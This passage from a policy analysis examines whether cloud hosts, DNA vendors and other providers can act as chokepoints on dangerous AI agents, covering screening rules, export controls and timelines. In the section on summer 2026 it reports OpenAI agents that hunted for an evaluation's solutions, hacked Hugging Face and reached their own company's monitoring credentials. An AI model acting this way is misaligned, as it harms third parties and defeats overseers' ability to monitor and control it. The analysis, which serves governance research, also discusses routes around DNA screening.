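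With this arrangement, every job passes through the screening service whether laboratories own 54 machines or 5,000, so adding machines doesn't add independent routes. This holds only if every machine enforces the check, and a manufacturer that leaves it out creates a new route. In the United States, buyers without federal funding can legally buy such a machine until Congress passes a broader law.

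Some users would prefer screening on the machine itself, because a connected device could leak valuable designs. According to IFP's 2024 report, this has two disadvantages: the machine needs regular updates as scientists identify new dangerous sequences, and an isolated machine can refuse a job but can't report it. A central service can detect repeated attempts and alert the authorities, which raises r in the model above.

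Central permission also has a drawback, since a laboratory can't work while the service is down. The American policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The rule's value will depend largely on how strict those conditions turn out to be.

Machines already in use are harder to control. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report relaying coverage from *Science*, notes that the policy applies only to new machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Because today's machines make short strands, exempting existing machines is less serious now than it would be after a longer-strand machine had sold widely. The policy takes full effect eleven months before the median forecast for a 5,000-base-pair machine, which suggests that controlling new machines could remain useful for some years.

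The policy's timetable depends on resources that may not be available. NIST has 340 days to write standards, verify tools and test suppliers, and Drew Endy of Stanford University questions whether it will have the money. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

### Checking the reagents

A synthesizer uses up nucleotides and other reagents, so its owner has to keep buying them. US guidance from 2023 recommends that manufacturers screen customers who buy proprietary reagents made for a particular machine. IFP proposes adding a tracking system modelled on the one for prescription drugs. Each transfer would leave a signed record of the sender, recipient and time.

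Checking customers when they order reagents can cover machines sold before any rule required signed permissions, because their owners need supplies too. It could also reveal that a machine had changed hands, if an unfamiliar customer started ordering supplies for it. But an order shows only who is buying and how much, and the same reagents can make a harmless gene or a dangerous one. The check also depends on the manufacturer being the only source of the reagents. It should work best for machines that use proprietary enzymes, and less well for older chemical synthesizers if several companies sell their reagents.

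### Why vendors may keep the market

Buying DNA from a vendor has several commercial advantages over making it on a machine in the laboratory. A $190,000 synthesizer costs as much as about 900 orders at $210 each, or 2,700 at $70, before the cost of reagents. Few laboratories order that much, and those that do can probably negotiate a discount.

Better chemistry may not help benchtop synthesizers catch up with vendors, because vendors can adopt it too. In 2024, a standard industrial process made about one error in 7,500 bases, and a newer enzymatic process made about one in 70,000. At those rates, about 51% of 5,000-base molecules would be error-free with the standard process and about 93% with the enzymatic one. Both error rates come from vendors' factories, which can sequence the product and discard the failures. A benchtop machine would have to automate those steps inside a small device.

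One Metaculus forecaster doubted there was much demand for a 5,000-base-pair machine, since most laboratories can already buy shorter pieces and join them, but still expected somebody to build one within about four years.

Benchtop synthesizers appeal to buyers mainly because of their speed and privacy. In 2024 a vendor quoted 40 business days for a 12,000-base order. A company that tests a new design every week might pay a great deal to avoid that wait, and AI tools that generate more designs than a laboratory can test would strengthen the incentive.

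IFP's two reports differ on how secure the vendors are. The 2024 report calls synthetic DNA highly commoditised and says that some vendors sell below cost. The 2026 report says that gene-length DNA is hard to commodify and that this is one reason so few companies make it. The statements are compatible if short, simple pieces have become cheap while long, accurate ones have not. Vendors would then be least threatened by competition on orders for long DNA, which reveal the most about a customer's purpose. Low margins on other orders could drive some vendors out of business, but they also make screening costs harder to recover.

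A laboratory that doesn't want its own synthesizer can also hire a contract research company or an automated laboratory. These businesses already run experiments for remote clients, and an AI agent could order their services as easily as a researcher could. Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme to secure them, along with supplies of live pathogens. An automated laboratory doesn't create a new way around screening if it buys its DNA from a vendor that screens orders, but if it makes its own DNA, it needs the same screening as the vendor.

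## Whether providers can recognise dangerous actions and will refuse them

A company can stop an agent's dangerous action only if it recognises the action in time and is willing to turn the customer away. Both sides of the debate over chokepoints tend to assume that the companies agents need could do this, and they usually argue about whether agents will still need them. A DNA vendor can judge an order by its sequence, but most of an agent's other suppliers have much less information to judge by.

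### What each provider sees

How much a provider can recognise depends on what it sells.

| Provider | What it normally sees | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host that rents out machines | Billing details, number and type of chips, how long and how hard they run | What the customer's software is doing |
| Company that runs a model for its customers | All of that, plus the text going into and out of the model | What happens once the agent's commands reach other services |
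| Payment firm | Payer, seller, amount, disputed charges | What the buyer will do with the goods |
| DNA synthesis vendor | The customer's identity and the full sequence | Whether a customer with a plausible reason is telling the truth |

Cloud hosts have received the most attention. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles they could play in enforcing AI rules. As a securer, a host protects its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much computing power, which helps investigators after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their computing jobs match what they declared. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

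Record keeping is the easiest of these, because hosts need most of the records for billing. With the same data, a host could probably tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and estimate how many operations it used. But it can't find out what data went into the training, or what an agent is trying to achieve, without looking at the customer's code or data.

This also limits enforcement. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, and hosts do it regularly. They say a host cannot currently single out one model, even one that spreads like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose a firm runs 200 agents on rented machines and one starts attacking other companies. The host can close the firm's account and stop all 200, but it may be unable to find the one responsible.

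Hosts rarely inspect customers' computing jobs because customers trust them with medical records, trade secrets and government files. "Confidential computing" keeps data hidden from the host even while a chip is processing it. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest. If customers adopt it and nobody requires these proofs, hosts will know less than they do now.

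The proposal also targets a small number of companies whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Heim and colleagues leave out small customers on purpose, to spare them the burden. That makes sense for overseeing the training of leading models, but it would miss a group that rents one server to run one agent.

### Identifiers for agents

Giving each agent an identifier would let providers be more precise. Chan and colleagues propose adding certification and agent IDs to identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company. Certification provides checkable, revocable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do on its own. An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, and links to its certificates.

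If the firm's 200 agents had such IDs, a company under attack could report the ID of the agent responsible, and the firm could stop that one. The ID could show only that a real person is accountable, while a trusted intermediary kept the owner's name in case of legal action.

People can remove an ID that travels as metadata, though, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Like registration, IDs would help providers link an agent's actions to each other and trace its owner, but they wouldn't show whether an action is dangerous.

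Providers can look for suspicious behaviour instead, but dangerous customers are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a host has a million customers, ten of whom are planning serious harm. Its software flags 90% of the dangerous customers and 1% of everyone else, or nine dangerous customers and about 10,000 harmless ones. If each customer is worth $5,000 a year, closing every flagged account would cost the host about $50 million a year. Reviewing each flag for $50 would cost about $500,000, but the reviewer would need to know enough about the customers to pick out the nine dangerous ones.

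### American rules on identifying customers

The United States has been trying since January 2021 to make cloud providers verify the identity of some customers. Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Department to propose rules for foreign customers, and the US Department of Commerce (2024) did so three years later. Under the proposal, American providers would have to verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold accounts. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, says foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train powerful AI models.

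The industry was divided. Microsoft's head of government affairs said the company supported know-your-customer rules for AI infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Stronger foreign cyberattack defenses for cloud services sought*. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent scope and did not account for how little some providers can learn about their customers. It wanted the department to first promote industry programmes for deterring abuse.

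Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* still listed the government as processing them. The reporting requirement also drew on a 2023 order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. So American cloud providers still have no general duty to identify their customers, and the proposed duty would cover only foreigners.

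Export controls have moved faster. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) required recipients of certain chip exports to China to run rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other restricted countries.

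WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule makes suppliers ask questions, because the law presumes that an exporter knew of a violation if a foreign data centre won't or can't provide enough information to show that it complies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

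The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. A small group renting eight H100s would use about 1% of that. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, and hardly at all on what its agents do. Like the disconnection of Iranian banks from SWIFT, it targets a named class of customer. It will make it harder for Chinese companies to rent foreign computing power, but it wasn't designed to catch a dangerous agent run by someone in the United States.

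### Who noticed in the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 is a hard test of central control, because a single company, OpenAI, was operating the agents. OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability, and the agents were looking for the evaluation's solutions.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own servers and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The Record reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

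OpenAI (2026) says its security team also noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its servers and begun containment by the time the two teams spoke. OpenAI's agents were still running after Hugging Face's disclosure. On 19 July, the agents found a weakness in a machine underlying their test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The next day, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. It announced this on 21 July, about ten days after the intrusion.

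OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Central operation made this possible, and nobody could have done the same with a published open-weight model. But the shutdown came too late to prevent the attack, and the victim company rather than OpenAI stopped it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. This suggests that companies can recognise dangerous actions, at least when they run their own models and can read the inputs and outputs, but may not use that ability consistently.

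Axios reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company may not be able to rely on a monitoring system that its own agents can reach. An outside check would avoid that problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to AI companies that use their own data centres, but a company that hosts itself would still have no independent check.

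Other services didn't provide that check either. OpenAI found in its own review that the models had used accounts on four outside services during the attack, one to relay traffic and another to store data. It began notifying the owners.

Outsiders know less about the weeks before and after the attack. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the earlier warning signs and the slow identification afterwards.

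Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Axios reports that both have said their models hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the Anthropic tests went back to April, so more than three months passed before the public learned of them. In an Australian case, agents accessed a Medicare portal in June and nobody found out until August.

These delays matter most for attacks carried out entirely in software. A vendor can hold a DNA order for a week while it investigates, but an agent that has stolen a password can use it within seconds. A provider that needs days to recognise an attack can still do something very useful by limiting the damage and helping find the culprit, but it acts too late to prevent the attack.

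### Whether refusing pays

Companies' terms of service usually let them refuse a customer without any new law. Microsoft cut off some of an Israeli military intelligence unit's services in September 2025, after the *Guardian* reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft forbids mass surveillance of civilians, but it said it would not read a customer's content to investigate, so it reviewed its own business records and found support for parts of the report. By the time Microsoft acted, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings and planned to store them on Amazon's cloud.

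So Microsoft was willing to give up some revenue, but it acted only after journalists told it what to look for, and the customer could move to another provider. A provider has less reason to refuse a customer it expects to go to a competitor, because refusing loses revenue and prevents little harm.

In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank, a small bank in North Carolina, agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a fraud case brought by the US Justice Department. According to the government's complaint, the bank had let a payment processor withdraw about $2.4 billion from people's accounts and had earned more than $850,000 in fees. The bank had plenty of warning, since other banks had sent it hundreds of notices that customers hadn't authorised the withdrawals, and more than a dozen of the processor's merchants had over 30% of their charges returned.

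If a bank cares only about money and faces a $1.2 million penalty if caught, it will turn down $850,000 in fees only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 71% (850,000 ÷ 1,200,000). Raising the penalty to $12 million would reduce that threshold to about 7%, and legal fees and damage to the bank's reputation would lower it further. A law that applies to every supplier, as proposed for DNA screening, also helps because a refused customer can't take the fees to a competitor.

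Nvidia's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that legal pressure works on much larger companies. Shortly before the new export rule appeared, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An existing rule required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia's limit therefore looks like an attempt to stay within the law, even though it would lose some sales.

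The legal basis for the November rule may be less secure. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for authority over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to grant that authority by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill hasn't become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS clearly has the power to impose every part of the rule without it. If a court agrees, providers could again rent to the same customers without a licence.

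### Operation Choke Point

A government that can make companies refuse dangerous customers can also make them refuse unpopular ones. Operation Choke Point is the usual American example, though the official record is more mixed than its reputation suggests.

The Justice Department started the operation in 2013 to stop fraudulent merchants from taking money out of people's bank accounts. The department went after the banks and payment processors because fraudsters kept reappearing under new names. It sent more than 50 subpoenas, and Four Oaks was the first bank to settle.

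A wider effort by bank regulators caused the trouble. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published a list of 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high risk. The list included both Ponzi schemes and legal businesses such as coin dealers and sellers of ammunition, fireworks and tobacco. A 2014 report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee accused the Justice Department of using Operation Choke Point to force banks to drop lawful businesses, especially payday lenders. The FDIC withdrew the list that July.

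In September 2015 the FDIC's inspector general reported that the agency's part in the operation had been inconsequential and that he had found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But some bank executives told his staff that the list had given them the impression that the FDIC didn't want them to serve those merchants. In August 2017 the Justice Department told Congress that the operation was over, called it "misguided" and promised not to repeat it. An August 2025 executive order cited the operation as grounds for stopping regulators from pressing banks to close accounts for political reasons.

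The inspector general's finding about impressions is the most useful one for anyone designing gates for AI agents, because it shows that providers can refuse customers without a regulator ordering them to. A bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a coin dealer and fears an expensive investigation will close the account to be safe. Games shops did much the same in 2025 when they hid harmless titles to satisfy a vague card-network rule.

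A gate for agents would be harder to abuse in this way if a public law named the forbidden conduct, refused customers were told why, and they could appeal to someone other than the provider. Each of these safeguards has a drawback. For example, telling a real attacker why an order failed helps them with the next attempt, so providers might have to explain refusals based on missing documents but not those based on a dangerous sequence or a suspected intrusion.

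### When refusal drives customers away

Customers who never do anything dangerous may still leave a provider if they fear being cut off. Suppose a customer thinks there is a probability p of being cut off, that this would cost it L, and that switching providers would cost S. It should leave if:

p × L > S

This assumes that the new provider would never cut the customer off. If the new provider would do so with probability q, the customer should use p − q instead of p.

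| Customer | p | L | Expected loss (p × L) | S | Leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm whose provider refuses only clear crimes | 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Same firm after its provider starts refusing customers for political reasons | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Same firm, low risk, but switching has become very cheap | 0.1% | $10 million | $10,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
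| Attacker | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

Attackers leave however a provider treats its other customers, but ordinary firms stay as long as it refuses only clear crimes, so a provider that refuses narrowly keeps most of its customers. If it becomes unpredictable, ordinary firms leave too, and their business adds to the residual supply. A provider that wants to remain a chokepoint for dangerous actions therefore has good reason to refuse as little else as possible.

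In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the US government applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. By its account, only the official lost a service. The public statements don't make clear who decided on the disconnection.

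In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Microsoft replied that it valued the court as a customer and saw no obstacle to continuing to serve it.

The switching condition helps explain the court's decision even if Microsoft's account is entirely right. The move reportedly affected about 1,800 workstations. Suppose it cost €1,000 per workstation, or €1.8 million in total, and that losing Microsoft's services would cost the court a month's work. The court's annual budget is about €195 million, so a month's work is worth roughly €16 million. The court should then switch if it thinks the chance of losing the services is above 11%. These costs are guesses, but the court's officials were already under sanctions, and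 it had to consider that Washington might sanction the whole institution. Microsoft couldn't rule out a cutoff, since it has to obey American law.

The condition also explains why a good record isn't enough to reassure such a customer. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise lowers p, but a customer with a lot to lose may still find p too high. China reached a similar conclusion about foreign chips, even though switching away from them costs far more.

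A government department that moves its servers as well as its documents away from a provider also moves its agents, so any checks the old provider applied no longer cover them. The ICC itself poses no threat to DNA supplies, and dangerous agents are unlikely to be found in office software.

### Policies that make leaving easier

Governments are also trying to make it easier to switch cloud providers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its 2025 cloud market investigation that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It attributed this partly to technical barriers and the fees providers charge for moving data out, and recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft that could lead to binding requirements.

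The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave with no more than two months' notice and requires providers to help them move. From January 2027 it will ban most switching charges. European governments are also paying for alternatives such as openDesk so that a foreign government can't cut them off.

These policies make customers less dependent on one provider, which lowers prices and limits the damage when that provider fails or abuses its position. But they also reduce S in the formula, so customers will leave over smaller risks, and they help create the independent suppliers that make a gate easier to avoid. Competition authorities and the people who want to use concentrated providers as chokepoints therefore work against each other, often within the same government.

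Both can get much of what they want if the duty to check customers applies to every provider. The Data Act requires the old provider to help a customer leave, but doesn't require the new one to check who the customer is. If added, that duty would cover ordinary firms and make things harder for small groups, at least within Europe.

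## Which trend moves faster on plausible timelines

A duty to check customers is useful only if it takes effect before the people it targets can manage without the provider. An actor's exit date is the date from which it can complete an action by a bypass route at a price it can pay. The useful life of a chokepoint is the time from the start of a working gate to that exit date:

useful life = exit date − date of a working gate

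If a gate starts working in 2028 and a small group can avoid it from 2030, it is useful against that group for two years. If it starts working in 2031, it comes a year too late. Some actors can avoid a gate sooner than others, so a gate that is already useless against a state may still work against a small group for years.

The exit date often depends on price. An actor with a budget of B has to wait ln(P/B) / ln(k) years to afford a route that costs P today, if its price falls by a factor of k each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, someone with $1,000 has to wait two to three years to afford an AI task that costs $100,000 today.

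Physical goods get cheaper much more slowly. According to IFP, synthesizing the poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and the equivalent material now costs less than $1,000. The price fell by a factor of about 1.27 a year, and at that rate a hundredfold drop takes 19 years.

### A screening law and a DNA machine

A privately funded American buyer who wants a 5,000-base-pair piece of DNA that a screening vendor would refuse to make could bypass the vendor with a benchtop synthesizer that can make it. The Metaculus forecast put the first such machine in September 2028, with the middle half of the forecast between August 2027 and May 2030.

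The date the gate takes effect depends on Congress, because the White House policy that takes full effect in October 2027 binds only buyers with federal funding. NTI wants a broader law passed early in the Congress that begins in January 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. The bill before the Senate sets the same one-year deadline. If Congress passed a law in March 2027 and the Commerce Department met the deadline, the rules would start in March 2028.

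That is about the earliest realistic date. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates only from 31 August 2026, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Mehta and Hopkins name congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles to a law. Officials also missed their deadline for replacing the previous screening framework by 15 months, and a similar delay would push the rules back to June 2029.

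The table gives the useful life in months for several gate dates and three possible dates for the machine. The last column is estimated by linear interpolation between the forecast's quartiles.

| Working gate | Machine in August 2027 | Machine in September 2028 | Machine in May 2030 | Chance that the machine comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027: White House policy, grantees only | −2 | +11 | +31 | 29% |
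| March 2028: law with rules on time | −7 | +6 | +26 | 38% |
| June 2029: same law, rules 15 months late | −22 | −9 | +11 | 61% |
| January 2030: IFP's goal of 80% of suppliers worldwide | −29 | −16 | +4 | 70% |

A law that is on schedule is therefore slightly more likely than not to take effect before the machine arrives, and a late one probably won't. All four rows are based on the assumption that the gate works from its first day and stays in place, but a future administration could revise the White House policy.

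Adopting screening rules early can also delay the point at which buyers can bypass screening. The Senate bill covers companies that sell synthesis equipment to Americans, so a machine launched after the rules took effect would have to include screening, and a buyer who used it as sold could not avoid it. Machines sold earlier could remain in use without screening, so a six-month difference in timing could matter for much longer than six months.

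Short strands could bring the exit date forward. Monrad and colleagues write that new techniques for assembling genomes from short pieces make it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders. Machines that make such pieces are already on sale, and DNA Script has signed distributors for its model in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The White House policy covers orders of 50 nucleotides or more, but the purpose of a short piece is harder to identify than that of a whole gene, and a buyer can split an order among several vendors. The Senate bill would create a shared system for detecting split orders. In 2024 IFP thought it would be very challenging to build a viral genome from 120-base pieces, so the newer techniques may have opened a route that IFP did not consider in its forecast.

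A group with little money would have to wait longer to buy its own machine. The forecast price of the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine in 2030 is $190,000. If machine prices then fell as fast as the cost of the poliovirus material has since 2002, a group with $20,000 could not afford one until about 2039, although it might steal one or borrow time on one sooner.

The owner would also need supplies. Rossa (2026), in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, examined eleven families of machines and found that those able to make more than 1,500 bases with little skill or intervention depend on proprietary supplies. The study is short, but if it is right, manufacturers could still refuse to supply a suspicious owner after the sale.

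### A new hacking ability

Suppose a closed laboratory releases a model on 1 January 2027 that is much better at breaking into computer networks. The laboratory can screen its customers from the first day, so its control over access to that ability lasts until others catch up. In general ability, open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months, and models that fit on one gaming card lag by 6 to 12 months. Both lags are measured from the closed model's release, so they are not cumulative.

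The lag is longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. For models that run on a gaming card, the hacking lag has to be estimated using general tests, where small models trail the best open-weight ones by two to eight months. Adding the two lags gives an estimate of 8 to 15 months.

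| Bypass route | Exit date | Useful life if the gate works from release | Useful life if the gate needs a new rule that takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, general ability | May 2027 | 4 months | −8 months |
| Open-weight model, hacking | July to August 2027 | 6 to 7 months | −6 to −5 months |
| One gaming card, general ability | July 2027 to January 2028 | 6 to 12 months | −6 to 0 months |
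| One gaming card, hacking (estimate) | September 2027 to April 2028 | 8 to 15 months | −4 to +3 months |

A year would be fast for a new rule, since the Commerce Department took three years just to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Governments that want to control access to a new capability therefore need a standing duty in place before anyone knows what the capability will be.

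Laboratories can add some time by delaying release. Anthropic started using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model in April. Defenders gain from such a delay only if they can use the model or learn what it can do before release.

Closed laboratories can already no longer prevent some attacks by controlling access to their models. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because a published fix reveals a lot about the flaw it repairs. But any group with $1,000 and some skill could try it, and a closed laboratory's account checks would not stop them. Browser makers can do more by shortening the time between publishing a fix and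 delivering it.

### Exit dates by sector and actor

The table below applies the same test to one action in each sector. Entries marked "est." combine published figures with assumptions and are not published forecasts.

| Action | Ordinary firm | Small group or lone agent | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud: run a capable agent without a provider | Past: open-weight models on its own servers | Past for abilities more than about a year old; 4 to 15 months after release for new ones (partly est.) | Past: its own data centres |
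| Payments: pay a seller who accepts ether | Past: ether has no issuer to freeze it | Past, for the same reason | Past, for the same reason |
| Chips: train a model on GPT-4's scale without buying new chips from the leading suppliers | Past if it can spend about $35 million on renting existing chips (est.) | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 through a volunteer network (est.); unknown if it works alone | China: past, on Huawei's chips. Others: past if a provider will rent to them (est.) |
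| DNA: obtain a long sequence that screening vendors refuse | August 2027 to May 2030, if it can buy an unscreened machine | Past while some vendors do not screen; after that, August 2027 to May 2030 with about $200,000, or about 2039 with $20,000 (est.) | Past: it can order a domestic laboratory to make the DNA (est.) |

The $35 million is the cost of renting 10,000 H100s for 58 days at $2.50 an hour each. A firm that rents them avoids dealing with the chip makers but still depends on a cloud provider. The range for volunteer networks starts from Covenant-72B, whose training used about one-fortieth of the operations needed for GPT-4. If the computing power used for training over the internet keeps growing 20-fold a year, a network could close that gap by mid-2027. If it grows fivefold a year, closing the gap would take until mid-2028. Epoch AI doubts that the recent growth can continue.

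Better algorithms might bring that date forward. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4, released in March 2023, would now take about 3 × 10²² operations, close to what *Agora* used. But Covenant-72B used more than 15 times that amount and scored only slightly better than Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model weaker than GPT-4. The estimate is based on leading developers, and volunteer projects evidently haven't caught up with their methods or data.

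"Past" in the firm's column means only that a firm could leave, though most have little reason to. In the payments row, it refers only to the transfer, because the buyer still needs a seller who accepts ether without asking who is paying.

### How fast AI use is growing and where agents run

Exit dates show when an actor could avoid a chokepoint, but the chokepoint's value also depends on how many AI agents still pass through it. Counting the companies that use agents would not measure this, because the count would not show whose computers the agents run on.

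Spending by the companies that host closed models is a better, though indirect, indicator. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is quadrupling each year. That suggests large providers still handle a great deal of AI use, although the total includes the cost of training models and doesn't measure how many agents people run at home.

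Demand for tokens seems to be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that it is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold. If both rates held for a year, demand would roughly triple relative to supply. Scarcity makes it easier for a provider to refuse a customer it has doubts about, because another customer will take the capacity. It also gives customers a reason to buy their own hardware, if they can find any at a reasonable price.

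Even if providers host nearly all agents, the number outside their control could grow quickly. If hosted agents increased from 1 million to 10 million while local ones increased from 10,000 to 200,000, the hosted share would fall only from 99% to 98%. That high share would help with controlling ordinary misuse, but preventing a catastrophe would be harder because 20 times as many agents would be outside the providers' control.

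### If AI progress is fast

Faster AI could bring exit dates forward by speeding up engineering, or it could strengthen central providers by making their computing power more valuable. The fast scenario here comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, which forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

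In its August 2026 update, the group judged that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The group's simplest model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes them twice as fast and will make them 20 times as fast when the automated coder arrives. He also estimates that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

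The starting speed-up is very uncertain. METR found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study it thought probably underestimated the effect, while Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times. Starting from 1.2 and keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers would move the date to May 2029. Another author puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. All the forecasts assume that only technical limits slow progress. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so these dates can shift by more than a year between editions.

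The effect on access to models depends on who gets the automated coder. If closed laboratories and open-weight developers both doubled their speed, today's four-month lag would shrink to two months. If only the closed laboratories doubled their speed, an ability that appeared a year into the acceleration would take 16 months to reach an open-weight model. The laboratories could then control access to new abilities for longer, but abilities already in open-weight models would stay available to everyone.

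Governments would need to notice the change quickly. In simulations, Epoch AI's index could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. If followers had sped up too, the two-month useful life of a new gate might be over by then.

Chip factories would probably change more slowly than software, because engineers still have to build and test machines. The AI Futures Project's basic model leaves out the automation of hardware research, but two of its authors adjust for it. One thinks that, with this included, the gap between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work is quite unlikely to be five years or more. If the automated coder arrived in 2028, that kind of AI could be designing lithography equipment by 2033, perhaps in time to help a rival supply chain.

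In a fast scenario, the companies with the most chips could run the most automated engineers. Rapid progress therefore makes central computing power more valuable in any contest that depends on being ahead, even as it makes any given level of ability cheaper to reach.

For DNA, a modest acceleration could change whether the machine or the law comes first. If AI doubled the speed of all remaining engineering from July 2027, a machine expected in September 2028 would arrive in February 2028, a month before the earliest realistic date for a law. Doubling is an extreme assumption, because faster programming does little to speed up the chemistry.

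AI could instead increase the number of people able to misuse DNA. IFP describes a trial in which 153 biology novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Mid-2025 models did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but those with access to AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Better models could lead to more attempts at misuse well before any new machine arrives.

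### If AI progress is slow

The AI Futures Project also allows for much slower progress. The author who gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 also gives it a 20% chance of arriving after January 2035. That author thinks progress could slow if AI systems' judgement and alignment improve more slowly than their technical skill. Another author guesses that limits on training data would delay the automated coder a little. The slow scenario here assumes that it arrives after 2035.

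Slow progress would help most where the exit date has not yet passed. The forecast for DNA machines dates from 2024 and does not depend on an automated coder, so September 2028 remains a reasonable guess, and Congress would have a fair chance of acting in time. China would still be unable to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and its largest projects would depend on foreign chip suppliers until then.

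Slower AI progress would help much less with models that people have already downloaded. Open models could also stay four to seven months behind closed ones, however slow progress became, as long as both advanced at the same rate. There would be fewer dangerous new abilities for a gate to cover each year. Central computing power would also matter somewhat less, because a developer would gain less from having far more of it than everyone else.

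### What would reverse each result

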